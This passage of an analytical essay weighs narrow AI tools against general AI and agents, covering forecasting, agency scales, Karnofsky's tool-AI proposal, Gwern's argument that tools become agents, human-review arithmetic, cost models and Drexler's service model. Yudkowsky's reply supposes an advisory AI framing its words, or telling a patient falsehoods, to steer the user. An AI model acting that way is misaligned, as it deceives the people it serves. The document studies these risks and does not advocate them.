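Dawes describes a case in which separating the two questions helped. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about ballistics. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers used a formula that weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less than the old one, and the city adopted it. The formula worked because people had first supplied the aims and a list of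 bullets, and it could not have produced an option outside that list, such as having officers fire less often.

A decision also requires knowing what an action will change, and ordinary forecasts don't provide this. Astral Codex Ten separates a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another happens, from a causal one, which says what difference the first event makes. Consider the question whether the economy will be weak next year if the opposition wins an election. Suppose that:

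- there is a 50% chance that a slump has already begun;
- the opposition has an 80% chance of winning in a slump and 40% otherwise;
- the economy has a 70% chance of being weak next year after a slump and 20% otherwise, whoever governs.

The chance of a weak economy is then 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. Both forecasts are correct, but by assumption the election result has no effect on the economy, so a voter would be wrong to treat the 20-point gap as an effect of electing the opposition.

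Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to these harder ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse on them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Causal forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can rerun an election with the other result. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This is a sensible test of whether a system can tell the three kinds of forecast apart, though a game is much simpler than an economy.

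Forecasts over many years are largely untested too. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in such forecasts. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests their usual method, starting from how often something happened in the past, may fail in a field that is changing so fast. If so, this weakness resembles the one weather models have with record heat.

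Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and gets a small tip partly as a result. A system that forecasts which firms will fail could likewise help cause those failures if banks stopped lending to the firms on its list. Even a predictor with no goals of its own, which some researchers want to build, could affect events if people acted on its forecasts.

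Betting comes closest to a decision that can be made from a forecast alone. The aim is to make money, the options are to buy or sell, and a small bet does not affect the event. Forecasting companies have done well there, and hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy their forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times reports that one forecasting company, FutureSearch, put $100,000 into bets where its AI disagreed with the market and was up 6% within months. By contrast, a minister deciding whether to close a hospital has to work out the aims, alternatives and consequences before a probability is of much use.

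## Whether these systems are tools or agents

A person decides how to act on a forecast, but a driverless car makes its own decisions and carries them out. In the argument that narrow AI is enough, both count as tools. Whether that label fits has to be checked for each system, because a system can have a lot of one feature of agency and very little of another.

### Scoring a car, an image reader and a weather model

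Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel divide agency into four dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and grade each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how much a system does without direction. At level 1 it automates a single task while a person directly oversees everything else. At level 4 it does the whole job alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5 nobody oversees it.
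- Efficacy is how far it can change its surroundings. The grade depends on how much it can do and on where its actions take effect, which may be inside a simulation, in the real world but only through people, or directly in the physical world.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through pursuing one goal directly (level 1) and balancing many subgoals (level 4), to generating new goals and interpreting vague ones (level 5).
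- Generality runs from a single task (level 1) to everything people can do with their minds (level 5).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled the first four systems in the table. The last two rows apply their definitions to a mammogram reader such as Vara's and a weather model such as GraphCast.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | Low (transport only) |
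| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operating a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mammogram reader | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weather model | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An efficacy of 2 is reasonable even for a program that only produces numbers. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for influencing what people think and do, and a diagnostic program's score has the same kind of effect when it makes a radiologist look again at an X-ray.

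The car is a narrow system, but it scores higher on autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 that could control a web browser, and equals it on goal complexity. Current general agents can do far more than that model, but the comparison still shows that a system doesn't have to be general to be an agent.

The mammogram reader is a tool, at least as screening programmes use it now. It takes in X-rays, returns a score and stops. The developers' goal in training it was to reduce its errors, but the finished program doesn't choose between actions to achieve a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not count a system without a goal as an agent.

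Vara's software is a tool because a radiologist also looks at the X-rays. If the German programme let the software clear the examinations it tags as normal, more than half of the women would get a result without anyone having looked at their X-rays. The same software still wouldn't be an agent, but it would no longer be a tool, because its output would take effect without a person reviewing it. So showing that a system is not an agent doesn't show that a person is in charge.

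A weather model is also a tool, since it computes a forecast and people act on it. An energy company could connect the forecast to a program that buys and sells electricity automatically. The combined system would be an agent, even though the weather model inside it had not changed.

Bots that forecast world events are harder to classify. Like a tool, they output only a probability, but to produce it they choose what to search for and which results to discard, without anyone approving each search. The premise that narrow AI systems are not agents is therefore false for driving systems, true for image readers and weather models, and only partly true for forecasting bots.

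The stronger definition of an agent, as a system that forms its own goals, corresponds to level 5 on the scale of goal complexity. None of the systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled reaches that level, including the Waymo car and the general-purpose model that operates a computer, so none would count as an agent. On this definition, the premise no longer separates the specialised systems that its defenders recommend from the general ones they want to avoid.

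### Why a car cannot wait for approval

Waymo could not turn its car into a tool by having a person approve each manoeuvre. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres every second. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to see the proposed action and press a button, then:

13.4 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 20 metres

At 30 mph, a car that waits 1.5 seconds for a person to respond to its proposal travels about 20 metres before it starts to respond to a child in the road. Britain's Highway Code allows another 14 metres for braking, so the car would need about 34 metres to stop. At 65 mph, it would travel about 44 metres during the wait alone. Even 1.5 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that the person is already watching and doesn't stop to think about the proposal.

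People still control the car in other ways. Passengers choose the destination, Waymo decides which streets its cars may use, and remote workers can explain a confusing scene. But no one has to approve a particular swerve. Satellite navigation is a tool for drivers, but it leaves the steering and braking to a person, so it cannot prevent the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid.

### Karnofsky's tool proposal

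Satellite navigation is also the standard example in the debate about whether AGI could be a tool. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents (Karnofsky, 2012). A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces that part of his critique.

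Google Maps compares several routes, scoring each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who doesn't like that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky pointed out that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick the user into taking a particular route.

He described tools and agents as sharing a first step and differing in what follows:

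1. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have.
2. A tool then displays that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent carries it out.

If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for instance, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best candidates with a score for each.

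Karnofsky's proposal was itself a form of AGI. He believed that AGI "running in tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. His argument is about whether the system or its user should act, so people who cite him in support of narrow AI are misapplying it to the question of how general a system should be.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a planner may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what to collect next, and that people could gradually relax their checks as they saw that the recommendations were sound. He also anticipated the objection that some teams would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did, which he thought called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but he thereby accepts that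 there is an incentive to build agents.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, saw a draft, and Karnofsky published his comment with the post. Muehlhauser listed the point about tools among the complaints that he considered incorrect but that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply and a rejoinder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote the answer, arguing in part that software doesn't normally give advice. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without anyone's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act by themselves. He argued that people overestimate how much software communicates with them because that is the software they notice.

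His main objection was to the step in which the tool explains its plan. The full explanation for a move Deep Blue recommends is a search through billions of positions. A more powerful planner might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, but nobody could confirm from the explanation that the protein would fold as predicted, so the user would have to trust the plan.

The obvious remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but the program would then choose its words for their effect on the user, and that choice depends on what its designers tell it to aim for. If it aims for accurate beliefs, it could truthfully tell a patient that the disease is incurable, and the patient might despair and die sooner. If it aims for good outcomes, it might tell the patient something false because the falsehood leads the patient to do the right thing. Yudkowsky claimed that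 the English phrase "just make suggestions" is not yet a safe design, though he didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

He also doubted that a planner could be both very powerful and simple. Researchers spent some 15 years finding a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. No human brain can do this unaided, and people managed it only by studying the puzzle and inventing a better method. To beat humanity at such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code, which is far more complex than comparing routes to the airport.

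On the forum where the two men published their exchange, some readers objected that this covers only extremely capable planners. Google Maps is useful and does no original research. One reader added that automated theorem provers have found results that people had not, and did so without rewriting themselves. A program can therefore beat people at something without being the kind of planner that worried Yudkowsky.

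The rejoinder is right about narrow tools. A mammogram score is a single number, and the software doesn't choose words for their effect on the radiologist. Researchers can also check the score without understanding how it arose, by following the women for two years and counting the cancers. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against a tool that advises on everything, because its advice would often be too novel for anyone to check in this way. The exchange therefore suggests that image readers and weather models can stay tools, but leaves open whether AGI could.

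### Gwern's case that agents will win

Even if engineers can build safe tools, people might still replace them with agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives two arguments for this, one about economics and one about learning. The economic argument starts from the observation that people rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions wants to get to the destination, preferably without driving.

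The next step concerns speed. When part of a process gets faster, the parts that didn't change take up more of the total time, a relationship that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a person's review takes up a share h of the time, no improvement in the software can make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. Suppose a decision needs 10 seconds of computing and 10 seconds of review. Removing the reviewer would double the speed. Now suppose the computing becomes 100 times faster:

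- with the reviewer, 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 seconds
- without the reviewer, 0.1 seconds

Removing the reviewer now makes the process about 100 times faster. As the software improves, a firm gains more by removing the reviewer, even though the reviewer works no slower than before. Genewein, Franklin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect the same across the economy. In *From AGI to ASI*, they write that cognitive tasks which still need people would become bottlenecks, raising the pressure to automate them.

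The last step in the economic argument is that the person may start to make the results worse. Gwern illustrates this with advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings before the game.

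The less familiar argument is that a system learns more from the same effort when it can choose what to look at next. Suppose a researcher can take 100 measurements to estimate two quantities, one with a standard deviation of 3 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Taking 50 of each gives a total variance of 9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20, while taking 75 of the more variable one and 25 of the other gives 9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16. The total variance falls by a fifth, but a person or program has to notice which quantity is more variable and measure it more often. Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning, where programs can choose which examples to train on, which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute.

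Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just give advice. The proof works only if the agent has learned when to hold back, and people doubt that a new agent has. It also compares only performance, so an agent could match a tool on every task and still be more dangerous.

The economic part seems to me the stronger of the two.

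Many of the choices in the argument about learning take place inside a computation. An AI that reads mammograms, for example, isn't acting on the world when it concentrates on one corner of an image. GraphCast couldn't create weather to study, so it learned from a fixed record of past weather, and it still beat the leading physical model. Choosing matters more in open-ended work. Microsoft's MAI-DxO does well at diagnosis partly because it decides which question to ask or test to order next.

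### When a person improves the result

Gwern's chess example suggests that people help a weak program and hinder a strong one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) tested this idea across many fields by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

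The average covers two opposite results. Combining people with AI produced a gain when people were the better of the two and a loss when the AI was. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Combining them also produced losses in tasks that required a decision and better results in tasks that involved creating something, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them used systems that are now old.

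The reason is mostly arithmetic. A reviewer helps by correcting the AI's mistakes and does harm by overruling it when it was right. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer improves the result only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

The table shows what this requires of a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

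| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers the reviewer can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 98% | 10 | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |

As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for a reviewer to correct and gives more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly overrule, so a reviewer who once improved the results can start making them worse while working the same way. People who are good at the task tend to know when to overrule the AI, which probably explains the result with the birds. Reviewers can also accept too many of the AI's answers, and one who approves all of them doesn't correct any errors.

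Medicine provided an early example. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as their normal references. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it. The researchers had given it each whole case with a carefully written prompt, whereas the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use it.

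That gap was much smaller in later trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as the model alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, another trial from 2025, the doctor and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then compared the two assessments. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, depending on whether they or the model went first, against 75% for doctors with conventional references. The model alone scored 90%, though the difference from the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

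Doctors can learn to benefit from a model, but these trials don't show that they improve on what the model does alone. A hospital manager who took the results at face value might feel pressure to use the model without a doctor, because the hospital would be paying for a review that takes time and doesn't raise accuracy.

The results call for some caution because someone had already examined the patients and written up the cases. Screening also shows that a person and a program can each catch what the other misses, as happened in Germany's PRAIM study. The software interrupted only when a radiologist was about to clear a suspicious examination as normal, so it didn't interfere with most of the radiologists' correct decisions.

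### What keeps people in the loop

Competition does not always remove the person, since screening programmes have kept radiologists, who would be expected to go first. Germany requires two for every mammogram, and Sweden's MASAI trial kept at least one. Regulators have also let software do more without removing the doctor. A post quoted in Zvi's *AI #175* describes a medical platform from UpDoc, cleared by the American regulator, on which AI agents adjust medication and order laboratory tests under a doctor's oversight. Such oversight can mean approving every change or glancing at a list once a week, and the software would remain a tool only if the doctor approved every change.

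Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep radiologists. A radiologist who signs a report takes legal responsibility for it, and if software cleared patients alone, the hospital or the software company would have to take that responsibility. In an article on radiologists, Deena Mousa reported that some American malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. Waymo could remove the driver partly because it owns the cars and can carry the liability itself. Gwern accepts that law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters or shared faults may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

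Customers have also been slow to adopt general-purpose agents. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport recalls the promise that digital employees would arrive that year and quotes the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy as saying that the industry had made "overpredictions". Kahn (2025) reports in *Salesforce revamps Agentforce to try to pull customers across the gap* that Salesforce reworked Agentforce, its agent service for businesses, in October 2025 to help customers adopt agents faster than they had over the previous year.

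A year later, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two per million. The food delivery company DoorDash had received "maybe several hundred orders" from agents in total, and Airbnb described its number as immaterial.

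Uber's chief executive said that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food, so an agent can save little time. Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion. For someone who waits five minutes for a car and rides in it for fifteen, removing the 50 seconds of ordering shortens the total time by about 4%. Airbnb's customers have a different reason not to use an agent, since 80% of travellers say they enjoy researching a trip. Some shoppers also don't trust an agent with their credit card.

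These figures are weak evidence about the longer term because two of the agents concerned, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September. All three companies are also building AI features, so they have some interest in keeping customers in their own apps. The Bloomberg column *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026) reports that Muse gained 10 million users in about six weeks and that more than a quarter of them use it daily, although Apple, Amazon and several large banks are closed to it.

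Olson's evidence about businesses is stronger. The research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of the agents businesses had deployed were producing a robust return. Agents worked best on very specific jobs, such as matching invoices with purchase orders, and Olson asks whether cheaper, traditional software could do those jobs. That is a reasonable challenge to companies selling general-purpose agents, but it doesn't show that useful systems are tools. A program that matches invoices and pays them without approval is a narrow agent, like the driverless car.

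Unreliability probably explains much of the slow start. Olson describes users who have to check that Muse has read a bill correctly, and people who have to supervise a task may as well do it themselves. Commonwealth Bank in Australia planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing agents, then reversed the decision when calls surged. Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, and for many everyday tasks they still are. Slow adoption would count against that prediction only if it continued after agents became reliable.

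## From success in three fields to all useful work

Good results in driving, diagnosis and forecasting would show that general intelligence is unnecessary only if the other work people want from AI resembles those fields. The three fields are a poor sample for judging that, because people chose them after AI had done well there. Defenders of narrow AI seldom mention less successful narrow systems in the same fields, such as Cruise's cars and Epic's first sepsis model. A better approach is to ask why the successful systems worked and how much other work offers the same conditions.

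### What the three fields have in common

The narrow systems that did well had four advantages:

- The task hardly changes. Breast screening produces the same four X-rays of every woman, and the atmosphere obeys the same physics every day.
- People had recorded a great many examples. Vara had millions of X-rays for training its mammogram reader, and GraphCast had decades of weather records.
- Somebody can score the result. A car either crashes or doesn't, a biopsy shows whether a shadow was cancer, and tomorrow's temperature tests today's forecast.
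- The task comes up often enough to repay the cost of a dedicated system. Waymo spreads its costs over every ride, and a screening programme can use the same software on hundreds of thousands of women.

A system can sometimes work without one of these. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess without studying human games, because it could play against itself and the rules determine who has won. The equal-weight formulas that Dawes described need hardly any past cases if people choose sensible measurements. A missing score is harder to make up for, since developers use the score both to train a system and to test whether it works.

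Original research often lacks a quick, reliable measure of success. A chemist can use a narrow system to screen thousands of candidate battery materials, because a laboratory can measure the properties of each. But nobody has a set of correct answers showing which problem the laboratory should work on for the next five years, and a bad choice may look good for most of that time. A manager's results are hard to score for a similar reason. Sales may rise this quarter because she has exhausted her staff, and that rise will look much worse if half of them leave next year.

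One-off problems also lack past cases to learn from. A town deciding whether to rebuild a flooded district can get a flood forecast and a building estimate from narrow systems, but it has only one such district and will decide only once.

These gaps show that narrow systems are hard to train for such work. People already do this work without AGI, so the gaps do not show that AGI is required, but they do weaken the comparison with driving, diagnosis and forecasting. The same difficulty also arises within those fields. Waymo uses a model trained with Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, and general-purpose models produced the best results in open-ended diagnosis and in forecasting world events.

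### When one general system costs less than many narrow ones

Even where a narrow system could do a task, somebody has to pay to build it. Suppose there are n tasks, and a narrow system for each costs c to build. A general system costs G to build and a to adapt to each task.

n narrow systems: n × c

One general system: G + n × a

The general system is cheaper when G + na is less than nc, which means:

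n > G / (c − a)

If, for illustration, the general system costs $10 billion, each narrow one $50 million and each adaptation of the general system $1 million, the break-even point is 10,000 / (50 − 1), or about 204 tasks.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks in O*NET, the American government's catalogue of what people do at work, and identifies 420 that computer vision could at least partly do. The table applies the illustrative prices to both numbers.

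| Number of tasks | Narrow systems | One general system, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.5 billion | $10.05 billion |
| 204 | $10.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 420 (vision tasks) | $21 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 18,796 (all tasks in O*NET) | $940 billion | $28.8 billion |

Much of the list is physical work, and nobody would automate all of it. But anyone who wants AI to do most office work has a strong reason to pay for a general system, and there is little reason to buy one for a few dozen valuable tasks.

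The table also leaves out tasks that are worth more than a but less than c. At these prices, a narrow system for a task worth $10 million would lose $40 million, so nobody would build it. Once the general system exists, adapting it to the same task would gain $9 million. Such tasks can make the general system the better investment even when few tasks justify a narrow one. With 100 tasks that each justify a narrow system, the narrow systems cost $5 billion and the general one $10.1 billion. But if there are also 1,000 tasks worth $10 million each, the general system gains $9 billion from them, leaving it $3.9 billion ahead.

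*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a camera system that would check a bakery's ingredients for spoilage. Checking food takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across all the vision tasks studied, the paper finds that firms would save money by automating tasks that account for only 23% of the pay.

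A narrow system can still reach small customers if they share it. One company could sell the same spoilage detector to thousands of bakeries, and Li and colleagues find that such sharing greatly expands the range of tasks worth automating. So only a general system would serve tasks whose total value, across everyone who needs them, is small. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, a commentary on an earlier DeepMind model, suggests that a specialised psychotherapy bot might pay for itself but that a bot for writing news about religious institutions probably would not.

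Both cost studies also assume that firms tune a model someone else has already trained for the task. Their estimates of what a specialised system costs would be higher if every firm had to train a model from scratch.

### What the cost comparison leaves out

The formula assigns the same cost to every adaptation, but the cost depends heavily on how reliable the result has to be. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use for vision systems, halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much data. A general model might therefore reach a useful standard for $1 million and still need most of the $50 million to become as reliable as a dedicated system. This is why Li and colleagues expect many firms to stop at partial automation, in which software does the part it can do cheaply and people do the rest. They estimate that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts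 for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

Running costs favour narrow systems too. According to the forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which discusses a theory that many separate AI services could together provide general intelligence, general models cost more to run than specialised ones. Suppose each use costs r more on the general system. Building a narrow system then pays off after (c − a) / r uses. If r is one cent:

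$49 million / $0.01 = 4.9 billion uses

A translation service might reach that number, but a program that drafts planning objections never will. Developers can also build a narrow system that is cheap to run by tuning a general model for a task and then compressing it, much as Waymo does.

Prices leave out harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The same post points out that if most AI systems descend from a few base models, a fault in one base model could spread through the economy. A firm that adapts such a model pays nothing for adding to that shared risk. Narrow systems can harm outsiders too, as when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, so leaving out these harms doesn't always favor the general system. Any judgement about which kind society should prefer has to include them, but the formula can only be used to work out which is cheaper to build.

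### Drexler's case for many services

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most developed case that a large collection of bounded systems could do everything people want from AGI, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task with limited resources. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot of history and chemistry to translate well, but its developers would train it to use that knowledge only for translating.

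Drexler starts by observing that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability. To meet demand for new kinds of work, developers need a way to add services, and he thinks AI can increasingly add them too. Some services would interpret a request and propose a design, and others would train and test the new system.

He also describes how such a collection might match a request to the right service:

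1. Software turns the request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space, with similar tasks close together.
2. The software gives each existing service a position in the same space, according to what it does well.
3. It passes the request to one of the nearest services. Drexler cites a search method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million items in milliseconds.
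4. If no service is close enough, a development service adapts an old one or builds a new one, which takes longer and costs more.

He compares the services to tiles covering a floor, with gaps where nobody has yet built one. This is a good answer to the worry that narrow AI can only do tasks somebody has already named, because a new service can be added when someone requests it. The collection would also have practical advantages over a single large agent, since engineers could test each component separately and use independent systems to check one another's work.

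But Drexler writes that the "C" in his abbreviation, CAIS, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that a broad, integrated and extensible set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence. He does not claim that general intelligence is unnecessary, only that there is no need for a single agent that contains all these abilities and pursues its own goals.

### When a collection of services becomes general

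Suppose a company gives Drexler's system a task that no existing service can do. The system works out what the task requires, builds two missing services, combines them with three existing ones and returns a good result. The system has done intellectual work it wasn't built for, which is what people mean by general intelligence. It makes no difference to the customer whether one network did the work or 10,000 did.

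A defender of narrow AI could propose that people, rather than AI, build and combine the services. The remaining systems would then be narrow, but they would depend on people whenever the work was new.

The division into separate services may still matter for safety, which was Drexler's main concern, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that it would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a superhuman AGI. But he expected unified systems to replace them eventually, partly because many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote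 the essay.

Ngo also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If thousands of services need the same abilities, it would probably be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can learn new tasks quickly. Whatever combines the services would also need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a plan over a long period. That component would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this component into services as well, so their disagreement would be about whether a divided version could compete with a unified one.

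Drexler reasonably counters that people already achieve more than any individual can by dividing work within organisations, and that a single system doing such complex work would need similar divisions, hidden inside it. But everyone in a company has general intelligence, so the example is weak evidence that narrow parts are enough. An accountant can notice that the sales department has misunderstood a contract, which a program that only checks invoices would miss.

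Language models have since strengthened Ngo's side of the argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update of his report, Drexler says that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology now translates, summarises, answers medical questions and writes code. He concedes that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He adds that developers still adapt general models to particular tasks because this makes them cheaper and more reliable, and he still knows of no persuasive argument for building one powerful agent.

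### Where specialists lead and where general models have replaced them

Specialised systems have kept their lead in chess and protein structure. Dedicated chess programs such as Stockfish play far better than language models. General-purpose models have not made AlphaFold redundant either. It had much the same advantages as the mammogram readers, since DeepMind could train it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, and a regular contest tested its predictions against new, unpublished structures.

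However, a general model doesn't have to beat a specialist to use one. If it can run software, it can download a chess program and play the moves the program suggests. The specialist remains useful, but a person who wants to play chess, check the rules and write up the game can do all three through the general system. This is close to Drexler's collection of services, with a language model coordinating them.

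General models have been more successful in work with language. Drexler's 2019 report used translation as an example of a task that benefits from broad knowledge. A translator translating the word "bond" has to know whether the text is about chemistry, finance or friendship, and a model trained on all three has an advantage. Separate translation programs still make sense where volume is high, because they need much less computing power than a general model.

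OpenAI has alternated between specialized and general models for coding. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, first ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained further on code. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models and directed developers to its general chat models, which could by then write code well enough. It later reused the Codex name for versions of newer general models tuned for programming. These newer models are specialized in a sense, but they depend on general training and can do much besides write code.

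In 2023, Bloomberg trained a language model on general text and its own large collection of financial documents. GPT-4, with no comparable specialisation, soon did better than Bloomberg's model on several public tests, including questions about company reports. Small models tuned for one job still beat both at some tasks, such as picking out the names of companies and people. Banks also still use narrow programs to detect card fraud, because they have millions of past transactions to learn from and only a fraction of a second to decide.

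These examples fit the four advantages fairly well, though they are not a survey. Specialized systems have remained competitive where the data are unusual, results can be scored exactly, or the system has to be very fast or cheap. General models have taken over more of the reading and writing work, where knowledge of one subject helps with another. The balance has also shifted over time. In 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could do about 600 tasks, but O'Reilly noted at the time that it was generally worse at them than single-purpose models.

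### What demand for general models shows

Many people choose general-purpose systems when they can, as the 10 million users of Meta's agent Muse suggest. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) reports that individual officers and staff have driven the spread of general-purpose AI in British policing as much as official programmes have. The cost model would predict this, because an officer who wants help with an awkward letter would never get a budget for a letter-writing system but can type a request into a chatbot in a minute.

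This demand is much better evidence of a commercial advantage than of a need for general intelligence. Customers may buy a general model and use it for three tasks that cheaper narrow programs could do. They may also pay less than the model costs to provide because investors cover the difference. People often pay for things that make them collectively worse off, such as larger cars, which protect their own passengers but endanger people in other cars.

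Millions of people use today's models, which shows that the models are useful. But this is weak evidence of how much more people would gain from a system that could do nearly all intellectual work. Someone could reasonably want today's models and oppose such a system.

### The view that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this distinction matters as much as people think. They argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because nothing in particular happens when a system meets a given definition of it. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which visibly worked and changed the war immediately. A company that announced it had built AGI would still have to turn it into products, and its customers would have to retrain staff, reorganise their work and settle new rules. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

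Their view supports part of the case for narrow AI. If most of the benefit comes from fitting AI into hospitals, offices and factories, a country that improved its use of existing systems might lose little by reaching AGI later than its rivals. Their view also corrects the cost model, in which *a* covers only the technical work of adaptation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* imagines that automating each task separately would cost $1 trillion, whereas a general system would cost $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. The two approaches would then cost the same for one task, but the general system would be much cheaper from the second onwards. The post concludes that society could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. But if every task also required years of retraining and reorganisation, the change would not be sudden, however cheap the general system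 was.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less helpful to someone who wants to stop before AGI. If no clear line separates today's general-purpose models from AGI, there is no obvious place to stop, and anyone who recommends building narrow AI instead would have to say which existing models are already too general. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe general-purpose systems that spread slowly, rather than recommending specialised ones.

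### Why police forces might prefer narrow tools

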